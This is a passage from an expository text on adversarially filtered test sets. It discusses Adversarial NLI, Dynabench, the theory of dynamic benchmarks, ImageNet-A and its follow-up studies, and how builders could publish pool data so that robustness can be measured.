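A filtered set gets easier as more models surpass the reference model, and its builders can respond by filtering again with a stronger reference. If errors are nested, this moves the knee from the old reference's accuracy on the candidate pool to the new one's, for example from 80% to 90%.

| Model's accuracy on the pool | Filtered against the old reference | Filtered against the new reference |
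|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | 75% | 50% |

Models that had begun to score above zero on the old set drop back to zero on the new one, so it can't be used to rank models that score below 90% on the full pool. Above 90%, scores rise twice as steeply as before because the new filter keeps half as many examples.

Models' errors overlap only partly, so older models need not score zero on the filtered set. Suppose an older model solves some items that the reference misses, and these items make up 2% of the original pool. The older model scores 10% on the filtered set if the reference misses a fifth of the pool, 20% if it misses a tenth, and 40% if it misses a twentieth. As references improve, older models' scores on the filtered set therefore become less uniform, unless the share of the pool that only the older models solve shrinks at the same rate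 as the share the reference misses.

Repeating the filter also requires new candidates, which SWAG lacked when Zellers and colleagues reran its filter with BERT. Adversarial NLI avoids this problem because people write new examples for it in every round.

### The three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues tracked how often writers fooled each reference model and how much work it took.

| Round | Apparent model errors | Verified model errors | Tries per context (mean / median) | Median time per verified error |
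|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 / 2 | 125 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 / 4 | 189 seconds |
| 3, all texts | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 / 4 | 157 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 / 5 | 190 seconds |

The higher limit on tries after round 1 by itself raises the mean, but it can't explain why the median doubled, because the round 1 median was well below the old limit.

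The error rate fell most between rounds 1 and 2, when the reference model changed from BERT to RoBERTa and also got more training data, so it isn't clear how much the adversarial examples contributed. The comparison between rounds 2 and 3 is cleaner because the main change to the model was the added training data from round 2. On Wikipedia passages, the only texts used in both rounds, the verified error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%.

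Verifiers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only 49% in round 2. This drop is an example of the previous section's label problem in real data. The share of examples where the model disagreed with the writer but verifiers didn't support the writer fell only from about 11% to 9%, while real model errors more than halved. Repeating the process without verifiers would produce a worse test set each time.

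The references' scores on each round's test set show whether older models fall again:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 reference (BERT) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Round 2 reference (RoBERTa) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Round 3 reference (RoBERTa) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa trained on all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet trained on all three rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
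| *Random guessing* | *33.3%* | *33.3%* | *33.3%* |

Accuracy does fall on later rounds. The round 2 reference gets 69% on round 1 and 22% on round 3, and the round 3 reference goes from 71% to 20%. But the models' order on round 3 is the reverse of what nested errors predict. The oldest model, BERT, scores 8 points higher than the model used to collect that round. BERT is still below random guessing, so its higher score doesn't mean it is better at the task, only that its errors are less like RoBERTa's.

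The same bias affects XLNet, a language model that was never used as a reference. XLNet beats RoBERTa by 4 points on round 3 when both are trained on all the data, although RoBERTa is about a point ahead on the ordinary MNLI test.

A reference model's score on its own test set can't track progress, so Nie and colleagues suggest using the verified error rate instead. I'd trust that rate more because it can fall from round to round as models improve. But rounds are comparable only if their writers are equally skilled and their texts equally difficult. Writers were also paid more as the rounds got harder, which further complicates the comparison.

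### What kinds of reasoning the writers found

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) looked at whether the weaknesses changed along with the models. A linguist spent several hundred hours labeling all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of reasoning needed to get the right answer, sometimes giving an example several labels. A second expert labeled 200 of the examples, and the two agreed 92% of the time on the broad categories.

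| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (word meanings, negation, comparison, cause and effect) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference (who or what a word refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (wordplay, rearranged sentences, hints) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Plausibility and outside knowledge | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
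| *Linguist disagreed with the label* | *3.3%* | *2.5%* | *2.2%* |

The share of examples about numbers halved by round 3, and the fall seems to come almost entirely from a change of texts. Round 3 added fiction, news and other texts, which contain fewer numbers. Only 3.5% of the fiction examples involved numbers, compared with 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples. Working back from these figures gives about 40% for round 3's Wikipedia examples, about the same as in round 1. There is therefore little support for the idea that models learned to handle numbers from the earlier rounds and writers had to look elsewhere.

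Basic reasoning rose between rounds 1 and 2 even though both used Wikipedia. The rise may reflect the change from BERT to RoBERTa, though the writers could also have changed their tactics as they gained experience.

The last row shows that the share of labels the linguist rejected didn't grow as the reference models got stronger, so the verifiers seem to have done their job. However, some labels are now out of date. One writer's claim that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old" was true when written in 2019, because the original film came out in 1978 and the remake in 2004, but it is no longer true.

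### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds are too few to show where the process leads. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty by shrinking the task to ten paragraphs from old books. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or didn't. There were three groups:

- *No model.* Workers wrote statements without seeing any predictions.
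- *Fixed model.* Workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- *Updated model.* Workers started against the same RoBERTa, but the team trained it further after each round on everything collected so far.

Each group wrote 11,000 statements, 550 per round. Other workers then labeled each statement without seeing the writer's label. A statement stayed in if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after an initial disagreement. About 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group remained.

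To compare the data, Wallace and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on each group's examples and scored it on a separate test set about the same ten paragraphs. Eight researchers, three of them from the team, wrote 1,000 statements for this test set without trying to fool a model. The team dropped the 21 statements that too many crowd workers got wrong, and people scored 93.2% on the rest.

For the first four rounds, data written without a model gave the best results. By round 20, the order had reversed. The updated-model data gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the no-model data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the no-model data. The fixed-model data came in between. The advantage was smaller with ALBERT, a different model (85.8% compared with 83.1%). Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much.

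The three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy on two outside test sets with different passages. The gain therefore reflects a better grasp of these ten paragraphs and may not extend to the task in general.

For test sets, the more useful result is that workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate but fooled the updated model less and less often. A builder can keep collecting errors from an old reference model almost indefinitely, but they will have the same kind of difficulty. The statements written to fool the updated model grew longer and more complex in structure, and Wallace and colleagues also found them less alike. However, the study used only ten paragraphs, and the updated model could learn their contents, so the rate at which workers fooled it probably fell faster than it would on a full-sized benchmark.

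### A randomized study with one round

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, got a less favorable result. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages while trying to fool BERT, trying to fool another model called ELECTRA, or working without a model. Each group wrote five questions on each of the same 10,000 passages. Workers facing a model earned 15 cents extra for every question that fooled it.

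Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on equal amounts of data from each source. On adversarial question sets from earlier work, a RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat one trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 10 points. On twelve outside datasets, training on ordinary questions usually gave better results. For BERT, it was significantly better on nine of them, and by more than 10 points on six. Training on adversarial questions often helped on DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

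The two studies need not conflict. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round and measured success on unfamiliar texts. In Wallace and colleagues' study, ordinary data also did better in the first rounds, and there was no advantage on unfamiliar texts even after twenty rounds. The gains in that study came from many rounds and a test on the same passages, and Kaushik and colleagues had neither condition. The tasks also differ, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

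The reference model affects which questions end up in a test set. Among the BERT group's development questions, 50 of those that fooled the model began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large set of ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers asked for them less often. A later test set written against a model that is bad at dates would include more of those questions, and scores on the two sets would differ partly for that reason.

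### Why progress can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether repeated collection must keep producing better models. In their model, developers can always build a classifier with error at most ε on any data they are given. Annotators then find all of its errors, which in effect gives a perfect adversarially filtered set. Developers train the next classifier on an equal mix of the original data and every set of errors found so far. The final model combines all the classifiers by vote.

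If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each new classifier would avoid every error found in earlier rounds, so no two classifiers would share an error, and a majority vote of the three would always be right.

With a small ε, the classifiers' errors can overlap slightly. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data is representative of everything the benchmark should cover. The second classifier trains on a mix that is half original data and half the first one's errors. If it fails on at most 1% of the mix, it fails on at most 2% of each half. The first two classifiers therefore both fail on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of all examples. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03% for the first and third classifiers and 0.06% for the second and third. The vote is wrong only when at least two fail, so its error is at most 0.11%, down from 1%. In general, the error after three rounds is of order ε².

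More rounds do not carry the same guarantee of progress, because each one dilutes the mix. With ten equal parts, a classifier can fail on 10% of one part and still keep its overall error at 1%. With a hundred parts, it can fail, at the same overall error, on an entire set of errors that an earlier round had taught it to correct. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the mix or the votes, there are cases in which the final error is at least ε²/8.

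For ε of 1%, that floor is about 0.001%, far below 0.11%, so rounds after the third could still help a lot in practice. Shirali and colleagues tested whether the bad cases occur outside the proof by simulating the process on CIFAR-10 and SNLI. They used only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so that zero error was possible. The vote's error leveled off above zero on both datasets, however many rounds they ran.

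Wallace and colleagues saw gains well after round 3. This doesn't contradict the theory, because each of their rounds had only 550 statements, while a round in the theory reveals every error the classifier makes. Adversarial NLI hasn't shown much forgetting either. BERT trained on the first two rounds scored 57.3% on the round 1 test and 57.2% after training on round 3 as well.

Label noise adds to the problems of repeated filtering. Suppose 4% of a two-class dataset has random labels. Any classifier gets about half of those wrong, or 2% of the data. If it also fails on another 1% of the data, where the labels are sound, two thirds of its errors come from noise, and the next round gives those examples extra weight. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the noisy share is larger than ε, a substantial part of the mix stays concentrated on noisy examples for a number of rounds that grows with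 the ratio of the noisy share to ε. The result assumes that nobody removes the bad labels, so verifying labels matters more when the filter is repeated.

The theory offers a way past the ε² barrier. Organizers run three rounds, combine the classifiers by vote, collect the combined classifier's errors, and start another three rounds from a mix that includes those errors. Doing this three times reduces the error to order ε³, but it takes nine rounds of model building and up to nine rounds of collection, all in sequence. Another layer would take 27 rounds of model building. The longest study Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20 rounds, so the result shows that a better design exists, but organizers are unlikely to use it.

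Test sets from earlier rounds are worth keeping because a model that does well on the newest errors may have become worse on earlier ones, and only those earlier sets would show it.

### Dynabench and recent benchmarks

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) was the main attempt to make repeated collection routine. It introduced a public website where people tried to fool current models and other people checked the results. The site began with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. The inference task opened with a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, this time against two models with different architectures, to make the examples less specific to one design.

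*Dynaboard* (2021) added a system for scoring submitted models. Its inference benchmark combined SNLI and MNLI with all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, so a model couldn't do well by getting only the latest round right.

By 2022, Dynabench had broadened. *DataPerf* (2022), a set of challenges about improving training data, used the site to host its leaderboards and describes it as developed and supported by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. It's unclear how much adversarial collection still happens there.

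A 2022 shared task on Dynabench suggests why the approach is hard to sustain. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) describes writing 100 questions for the task's question-answering model, which stayed fixed throughout. An annotator working alone took about 26 minutes per success, compared with a median of two to three minutes for a verified error in Adversarial NLI. The tasks differ, so only part of that gap reflects a stronger model.

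The site also credited some wrong answers, because it counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the annotators' answer. When the right answer was "a sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", the model got credit for "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". Romero Diaz and colleagues counted ten such cases. They began asking for the "full location" of a plot because the model tended to give short answers, and they warn that many successful questions were unnatural. Repeating such a process against better models could yield increasingly strange questions that don't test reading any better.

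Recent benchmarks have mostly made one-off replacements instead of regular updates. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is effectively a second round of BIG-Bench Hard, but no third is scheduled. The clearest plan for regular updates is HLE-Rolling, the successor to Humanity's Last Exam. If its organizers screen new questions against the best current models, those models will start near zero on them, and a score will depend on when the questions were added. Publishing a separate score for each batch, as Nie and colleagues do for each round, would keep results from different years comparable.

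## What a filtered set can show about robustness

ResNet-50's accuracy is almost 90 points lower on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet-A photographs came from different websites, and the builders kept only those that two ResNet-50s got badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues present their test sets as measures of performance under distribution shift, but because of this filtering, the drop doesn't by itself show that ResNet-50 has very poor robustness.

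### New photographs and selected mistakes

A model's accuracy on the unfiltered downloads would separate the two effects:

total drop = (standard accuracy − pool accuracy) + (pool accuracy − filtered accuracy)

The drop from standard to filtered accuracy is the sum of two drops. The first, standard minus pool accuracy, comes from moving to new websites. The second, pool minus filtered accuracy, comes from selecting images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Pool accuracy cancels when the two are added, so a standard accuracy of 90% and a filtered accuracy of 2% are consistent with any pool accuracy.

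| Accuracy on the unfiltered downloads (hypothetical) | Points lost to the new source | Points lost to selection |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5 | 83 |
| 60% | 30 | 58 |
| 30% | 60 | 28 |

Both networks score 2% on the filtered set, but the one in the top row classifies photographs from new websites almost as accurately as ImageNet's own, while the one in the bottom row does very poorly on them.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy on the unfiltered downloads, but their dragonfly counts give an upper bound. An image survived only if both networks got all ten crops wrong. Those crops normally include the central crop used in a standard test, which would therefore count every survivor as an error. About 11% of the dragonfly photographs survived, so each network's accuracy on the pool was at most 89%, judged by the users' labels. It could have been far lower, because the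 filter also deleted images that a network got wrong on nine crops out of ten.

ImageNet-A's Fréchet Inception Distance of about 50 from ImageNet doesn't show how much of the accuracy drop comes from the new websites. The filter and the hand selection also affect the distance, and a difference in image statistics doesn't convert into points of accuracy.

Other test sets give a rough idea of the size of each effect. Recht and colleagues gathered new photographs without using a model to select them, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that this drop is less than 3.6 points. The earlier estimate from pairs of ImageNet models is more relevant to the effect of selection alone. A network comparable to ResNet-50 would score about 24% on the ImageNet validation images that ResNet-50 missed, about 50 points lower than on the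 full validation set, although the images come from the same source.

Selection therefore probably accounts for most of the drop on ImageNet-A. But the comparison may understate the effect of the image source. ImageNetV2's images passed a human check designed to match the original set's difficulty, while iNaturalist and Flickr users upload whatever they like, including photographs in which the animal is tiny.

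Hendrycks and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. Top-1 accuracy stayed below 2% and top-5 accuracy below 5%. If the unfamiliar look of the new websites were the main obstacle, training on photographs from them should have helped at least a little. The experiment adds mild evidence, because 80% of the set is only about 30 images per class and the cap on repeated confusions left few common mistakes for further training to correct.

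A cleaner experiment would apply the filter without changing the source of the images. Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't do this with ImageNet's test set because it is too small. Taori and colleagues suggest combining AFLite, which Le Bras and colleagues had already applied to ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and then testing later models. Any bend in the accuracy trend would then have to come from the filtering.

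### Failures that the images expose

A filtered set can be useful even if nobody knows how to divide up the drop. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found several recurring kinds of mistake:

- *Concepts stretched too far.* The networks confused metal with sundials and thin radiating lines with harvestman bugs. They mistook tricycles for bicycles, and digital clocks for keyboards or calculators.
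- *Color and texture.* Changing only the colors of one photograph turned a confident "banana" into the correct answer.
- *Background.* The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.
- *Instability.* In different frames showing the same swimming alligator, a network's answer jumped between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

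Networks that played no part in the filtering also fail on these images, so the mistakes are not just quirks of the two ResNet-50s. An ordinary test set also contains such images, but they are rare among thousands of easy ones. Filtering is probably the easiest way to find out how a kind of model goes wrong.

A filtered set is poorly suited to estimating how often each kind of mistake happens or to showing whether a suspected cause is real. Suppose half of the downloaded images had cluttered backgrounds and clutter had no effect on the networks. Half of the images that survived filtering would also be cluttered, and someone who looked only at those might blame clutter for the mistakes. To test that explanation, researchers have to compare the surviving images with the deleted ones, or change the background and see whether the network's answer changes.

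### Backgrounds and object size

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, did the second of these. They had noticed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than in ImageNet, with busier or stranger surroundings, such as a stingray lying on a shore. They took 100 images at random and applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influenced a network's prediction. In about 70% of the images that the network misclassified, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object.

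They then helped the networks find the object in two ways. First, they built each network into an object detector, which draws boxes around possible objects and classifies each box, and took the class of the most confident box as the answer. They trained the detectors on about 88,500 ImageNet photographs with boxes already drawn. Second, ten volunteers drew a box around the target object in each ImageNet-A image, and the networks classified only the contents.

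| Network | Whole image | Inside a detector | Object cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp (extra training on pixel-attacked images) | 44.7% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

Cropping by hand raised accuracy by 11 to 29 points. For three reasons, the effect of the background itself is probably smaller than that.

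ResNet-50 starts at exactly zero accuracy because the filter removed every image it classified correctly. Almost any change to the input will make some of its answers right. Using larger images, with some extra training at that size, raised its accuracy to 3.91%.

The volunteers also knew the label when they drew the box, so the crop indicated which object the network should name. The detectors did not have the label. They gained between 6 and 15 points over the same networks on inputs of the same size.

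Finally, cropping makes the object bigger, because the crop is enlarged to fill the network's input. Li and colleagues separated this effect from that of removing the background by shrinking each crop until the object was roughly its original size. ResNet-50 then scored 16.94%, compared with 25.17% when the crops filled the input. They attribute the first 17 points mainly to removing the background and the other 8 to enlarging the object. Since a freshly trained ResNet-50 gets 2.17% without cropping, about 15 points is a fairer estimate of the gain from removing the background.

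Enlarging objects helps ResNet-50 most when they are small. In 868 of the 7,373 cropped images, the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the photograph. ResNet-50 recognized 7.6% of these objects at their original size and 27.5% at twice that size. For the 2,140 images in which the object spanned more than half of the photograph, doubling the size added only about 2 percentage points. ResNet-50 recognized 11.9% of those large objects without their backgrounds, so neither clutter nor size explains most of its failures on them.

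These experiments identify two of the causes of low accuracy on ImageNet-A, but they don't show where the small objects and busy backgrounds came from. Small objects may be common in the source photos because people often photograph wildlife from far away, or the filter may have selected them because ResNet-50 is especially bad at small objects. Measuring object sizes in a random sample of the unfiltered downloads would distinguish these explanations.

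Li and colleagues also repeated the filter. They dropped images with very small objects, ran ResNet-50 on the cropped images and removed those it now got right. They re-cropped the rest so that objects took up about as much of the frame as in ImageNet. The remaining 3,286 images make up ImageNet-A-Plus. ResNet-50's accuracy was back at 0%, and the best network's was 49.6%.

Li and colleagues tested people on 600 of these images. They excluded two of the four volunteers for scoring below 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7%, more than 10 points lower than on the ordinary photographs, and there were 47 images that both got wrong. The networks also did worse on the images that people found harder, so some of the images a ResNet-50 filter collects are simply hard to recognize. However, most of the gap between people and the best network remained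 after cropping, and Li and colleagues attribute it to things like unusual angles and partly hidden objects.

How much the background failures matter depends on the use. Li and colleagues point out that many vision systems locate an object before classifying it. These systems already have the help that the detectors gave, unlike software that labels whole photographs.

### Testing claimed remedies

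Hendrycks and colleagues also use the set to check whether methods meant to make models robust actually do so, applying several of them to a ResNet-50. The table also gives standard accuracy on all 1,000 classes where Taori and colleagues list it for the same method, although the two teams may have tested different copies of the networks.

| Change to the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
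| None | 2.17% | 76.1% |
| Training against pixel attacks | 1.68% | |
| Training on images restyled as paintings | 2.30% | |
| AugMix (blends several altered versions of an image) | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Cutout (hides random patches) | 4.4% | 77.1% |
| MoEx (swaps feature statistics between images) | 5.5% | |
| Mixup | 6.6% | 77.5% |
| CutMix | 7.3% | |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% | |
| *ResNet-101, for comparison* | *4.72%* | *77.4%* |

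Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that some methods known for large gains on artificial corruptions don't improve robustness to every kind of shift. The strongest evidence is that training on restyled images raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, or about ten images out of 7,500. A test set of blurred and noisy copies of ImageNet photographs couldn't have shown this.

The middle rows are harder to interpret because even the small gains may have little to do with robustness. ResNet-101, a deeper ResNet-50 with no special training, gains 1.2 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on ImageNet-A. Cutout does about as well as ResNet-101 on both. AugMix does slightly worse on ImageNet-A at the same standard accuracy, and Mixup does about 2 points better on ImageNet-A. A slightly better network would therefore have gained most of what Cutout and AugMix add.

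The result for pixel attacks is even less informative. Training against attacks usually lowers standard accuracy a lot, and the ResNet-50s trained this way in Taori and colleagues' list score between 48% and 62% on ImageNet. Ordinary networks in that range, such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet, also score between 1% and 2% on ImageNet-A. The drop from 2.17% to 1.68% is about twice its standard error, so it may be real, but it is consistent with the network having lower standard accuracy, on the flat part of the curve. A method could make such a network much better at classifying images from new websites without noticeably raising its ImageNet-A score.

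Extra training data creates the opposite problem, a very large gain that is easy to overrate. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) compared a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet with networks first trained on about a billion noisily labeled Instagram images. With the same architecture, the extra data raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.3% to 82.2%, and the largest Instagram-trained network reached 85.4%. The gains on ImageNet-A were far larger. Orhan suggests that ImageNet-A, together with two sets of artificially altered images, may therefore be a more useful measure of progress than ImageNet.

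Filtering against a reference model makes sense for a test that needs to separate strong models. But on the steep part of the curve, nearly any improvement to a model raises ImageNet-A accuracy more than ImageNet accuracy, so the ratio of the two gains isn't evidence that the extra data made the networks more robust. The gains on the two altered sets are better evidence, because those sets weren't filtered against a model.

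Orhan also tested whether the networks still had the weaknesses that ImageNet-A is supposed to penalize. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the Instagram-trained networks classified by shape 39% to 43% of the time, compared with 26% for the ImageNet-trained network and 96% for people. They still relied mostly on texture despite their large gains on ImageNet-A. Their resistance to pixel attacks was also weak, with accuracies of 30% to 41% against a ten-step attack and at most 0.3% against a 50-step attack.

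The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. The EfficientNet trained on 300 million extra images scored 83.7% on ImageNet-A, more than 80 points above ResNet-50, according to Li and colleagues. But on ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues found that it was only 1.1 points above the ordinary trend.

This matters for their conclusion that filtering doesn't necessarily create a harder shift. If the remaining gap on a test closes mostly because models improve in general, closing it is weak evidence of robustness, and the gap itself was weak evidence of fragility. A low score on ImageNet-A still shows that a model misclassifies photographs most people can recognize, but not that it would lose much accuracy on an ordinary batch of photographs from a new place.

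### Effective robustness when the trend bends

Effective robustness, a model's accuracy above what the trend predicts, is meant to remove the influence of general accuracy. It works only if the predicted trend has the right shape. Suppose six ordinary models have no special robustness, and their filtered accuracy is 2% up to a standard accuracy of 90% and then rises by 8 points per point. Fitting one straight line to them on ordinary axes gives these results:

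| Standard accuracy | Filtered accuracy | Predicted by the straight line | Apparent effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 2% | −7.1% | +9.1 |
| 88% | 2% | 2.9% | −0.9 |
| 90% | 2% | 13.0% | −11.0 |
| 92% | 18% | 23.0% | −5.0 |
| 94% | 34% | 33.1% | +0.9 |
| 96% | 50% | 43.1% | +6.9 |

The weakest model appears the most robust, and the model at the knee of the curve, with 90% standard accuracy, appears the most fragile. A training trick that only raised a model's standard accuracy from 90% to 92% would seem to add 6 points of effective robustness. Using logit axes changes the effective robustness values and some of their signs, but the model at 90% still falls furthest below the line.

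Taori and colleagues therefore fit two lines, one on each side of ResNet-50's accuracy, and measured each model against the line for its side. This would correctly put all six models in the example at zero. They then asked whether models that resist artificial changes to images also do better than expected on ImageNet-A. Among the models with a robustness method or extra data, the correlation was 0.02 for average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.12 for pixel attacks. Only one of the dozens of individual corruptions and attacks they tried had a correlation beyond ±0.2, and that correlation was negative.

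For comparison, resistance to pixel attacks had a correlation of 0.84 with effective robustness on one of the tests of consistency across video frames. Artificial tests can predict robustness to some natural shifts, but they didn't predict it for ImageNet-A. When the team plotted only ResNet-50 variants, robustness methods had little effect on ImageNet-A accuracy, in line with the small gains Hendrycks and colleagues measured.

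The missing correlation is weaker evidence on a filtered set than it would be on ImageNetV2, for a different reason on each side of the knee. Below the knee, where many of the networks trained against pixel attacks fall, all models score within a point or two of chance, so effective robustness can barely vary even if the models are very different. Above the knee, the line is so steep that an error of half a point in a model's standard accuracy moves its effective robustness by 4 points or more. That noise could easily hide real differences between models.

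The assumed position of the bend is another source of error. If ImageNet-A's strict filter moved the real bend to the right of ResNet-50's accuracy, models with accuracies between the two would look less robust than they are.

Even with a perfect baseline, a model can score above the curved trend either because it handles images from new websites better or because its mistakes happen to differ from ResNet-50's. Only the first is robustness to a shift, and telling the two apart would again require scores on the unfiltered downloads.

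### Recovering accuracy on the original distribution

People usually want to know how well a model will do on the task itself, and a test set that leaves out everything an older model could do is a poor sample of that task. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) make this objection in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, using the example of a self-driving car. If the journeys people take haven't changed, the car's average performance on unusually hard journeys is the wrong estimate of how well it will drive. The paper also shows when the right estimate can be recovered from the hard set.

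Start by giving each item a difficulty h, such as the average error rate of many earlier models on it. A model's accuracy on any set is then

accuracy = Σ p(h) · acc(h), summed over the difficulty levels

where p(h) is the share of items at level h and acc(h) is the model's accuracy on those items. A set with more hard items has a different p(h). If it contains the same kinds of items *within* each level, acc(h) stays the same. Anyone who knows the original p(h) can put it back into the formula and get the original accuracy.

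The condition is that the filter changes how often each difficulty level appears but not which items appear at a given level. For example, a builder could draw 200 items from a pool of 1,000 with three difficulty levels, sampling at random within each level but taking more items from the hard ones.

| Difficulty | Items in the pool | Items in the hard set | Model's accuracy at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
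| Easy | 600 | 30 | 95% |
| Medium | 300 | 80 | 70% |
| Hard | 100 | 90 | 30% |

The model scores about 56% on the hard set. Its accuracy on the pool is the average of the three accuracies weighted by the pool's shares, 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 81%.

Suppose instead that the 200 items are ones that a reference model got wrong, with the same number at each level as before. The reference model is right on 80% of the pool but scores zero at every level of the filtered set, so no reweighting can recover the 80%. The other model, whose errors partly overlap with the reference's, might get 70% of the easy items, 35% of the medium ones and 27% of the hard ones. Its raw score is then about 37%. Reweighting raises this to 55%, which is still 26 points below its accuracy on the pool, because reweighting treats the 30 easy items as typical of their level when they were selected because a similar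 model got them wrong.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the recovery on three small image datasets, using image difficulties from earlier work and five difficulty levels. They made harder versions of the datasets by adding the hardest held-out images to a random sample, trained networks on these versions, and compared the recovered accuracy with the accuracy measured on the original distribution. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 scored 69.1% on one harder version and 76.7% on the original distribution, and its recovered accuracy was 76.4%. A simpler network scored 26.6% and 33.8%, and its recovered accuracy was 33.6%.

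The method was less accurate when Mehrbakhsh and colleagues balanced the classes among the hard images, changing which images appear at each level. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the simple network's accuracy on the original distribution was 75.0%, but the method recovered a figure of 78.8%. The error is small because balancing the classes is a mild change compared with selecting one network's mistakes. They designed their sets to meet the condition or nearly meet it, so their results show that the arithmetic works in practice but aren't evidence about sets that break the condition badly.

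ImageNet-A breaks the assumption behind this reweighting in several ways. The filter kept only images that two particular networks misclassified, so the easy images that remain are the ones those networks happened to get wrong. The cap on repeated confusions and the students' choices then changed the mix again. Images that ResNet-50 recognizes easily are absent, and reweighting can't restore a difficulty level that has no images. Even a perfect recovery would give accuracy on the downloaded images before filtering, and their difference from ImageNet is the other half of the original question. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say that test set builders usually select hard examples in ways that make recovery impossible.

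They recommend plotting accuracy at each difficulty level instead of reporting a single average. That would still be worth doing for a filtered set, as long as readers don't take the curve to describe typical images at each level.

### What a builder should publish

Most of the ambiguities above come from missing information about the pool, and the builder is often the only one who has it. The useful items are cheap compared with the months of work that Hendrycks and colleagues' students spent on selection:

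- *A random sample of the pool, taken before the filter, with models' scores on it.* People should check its labels as carefully as those of the final set, and score the models on the same classes. With 2,000 images, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of about 2 points either way, which is plenty for dividing a drop of 90 points.
- *The number of items left after each stage, for every class.* If 11% of the pool survives the reference model and another model gets half of those survivors right, its accuracy on the pool is at most 94.5%. If errors are nested, it is exactly that. Hand selection breaks the calculation, so the builder should also report scores on the survivors before anyone chooses among them.
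- *The reference model itself, with its answers, thresholds and crops.* Other researchers could then rerun the filter with a different model, as Phang and colleagues did for language, and see how much the results depend on ResNet-50.
- *A difficulty score for each item in the pool, including the deleted ones.* It should come from a varied group of models that existed before the set, so that later models can't influence it.
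- *Human accuracy on both the final set and the random sample.* People who have never seen the images would give a better baseline than the students who built the set, and their scores on the unfiltered sample would show how much of the difficulty the filter added for them too.
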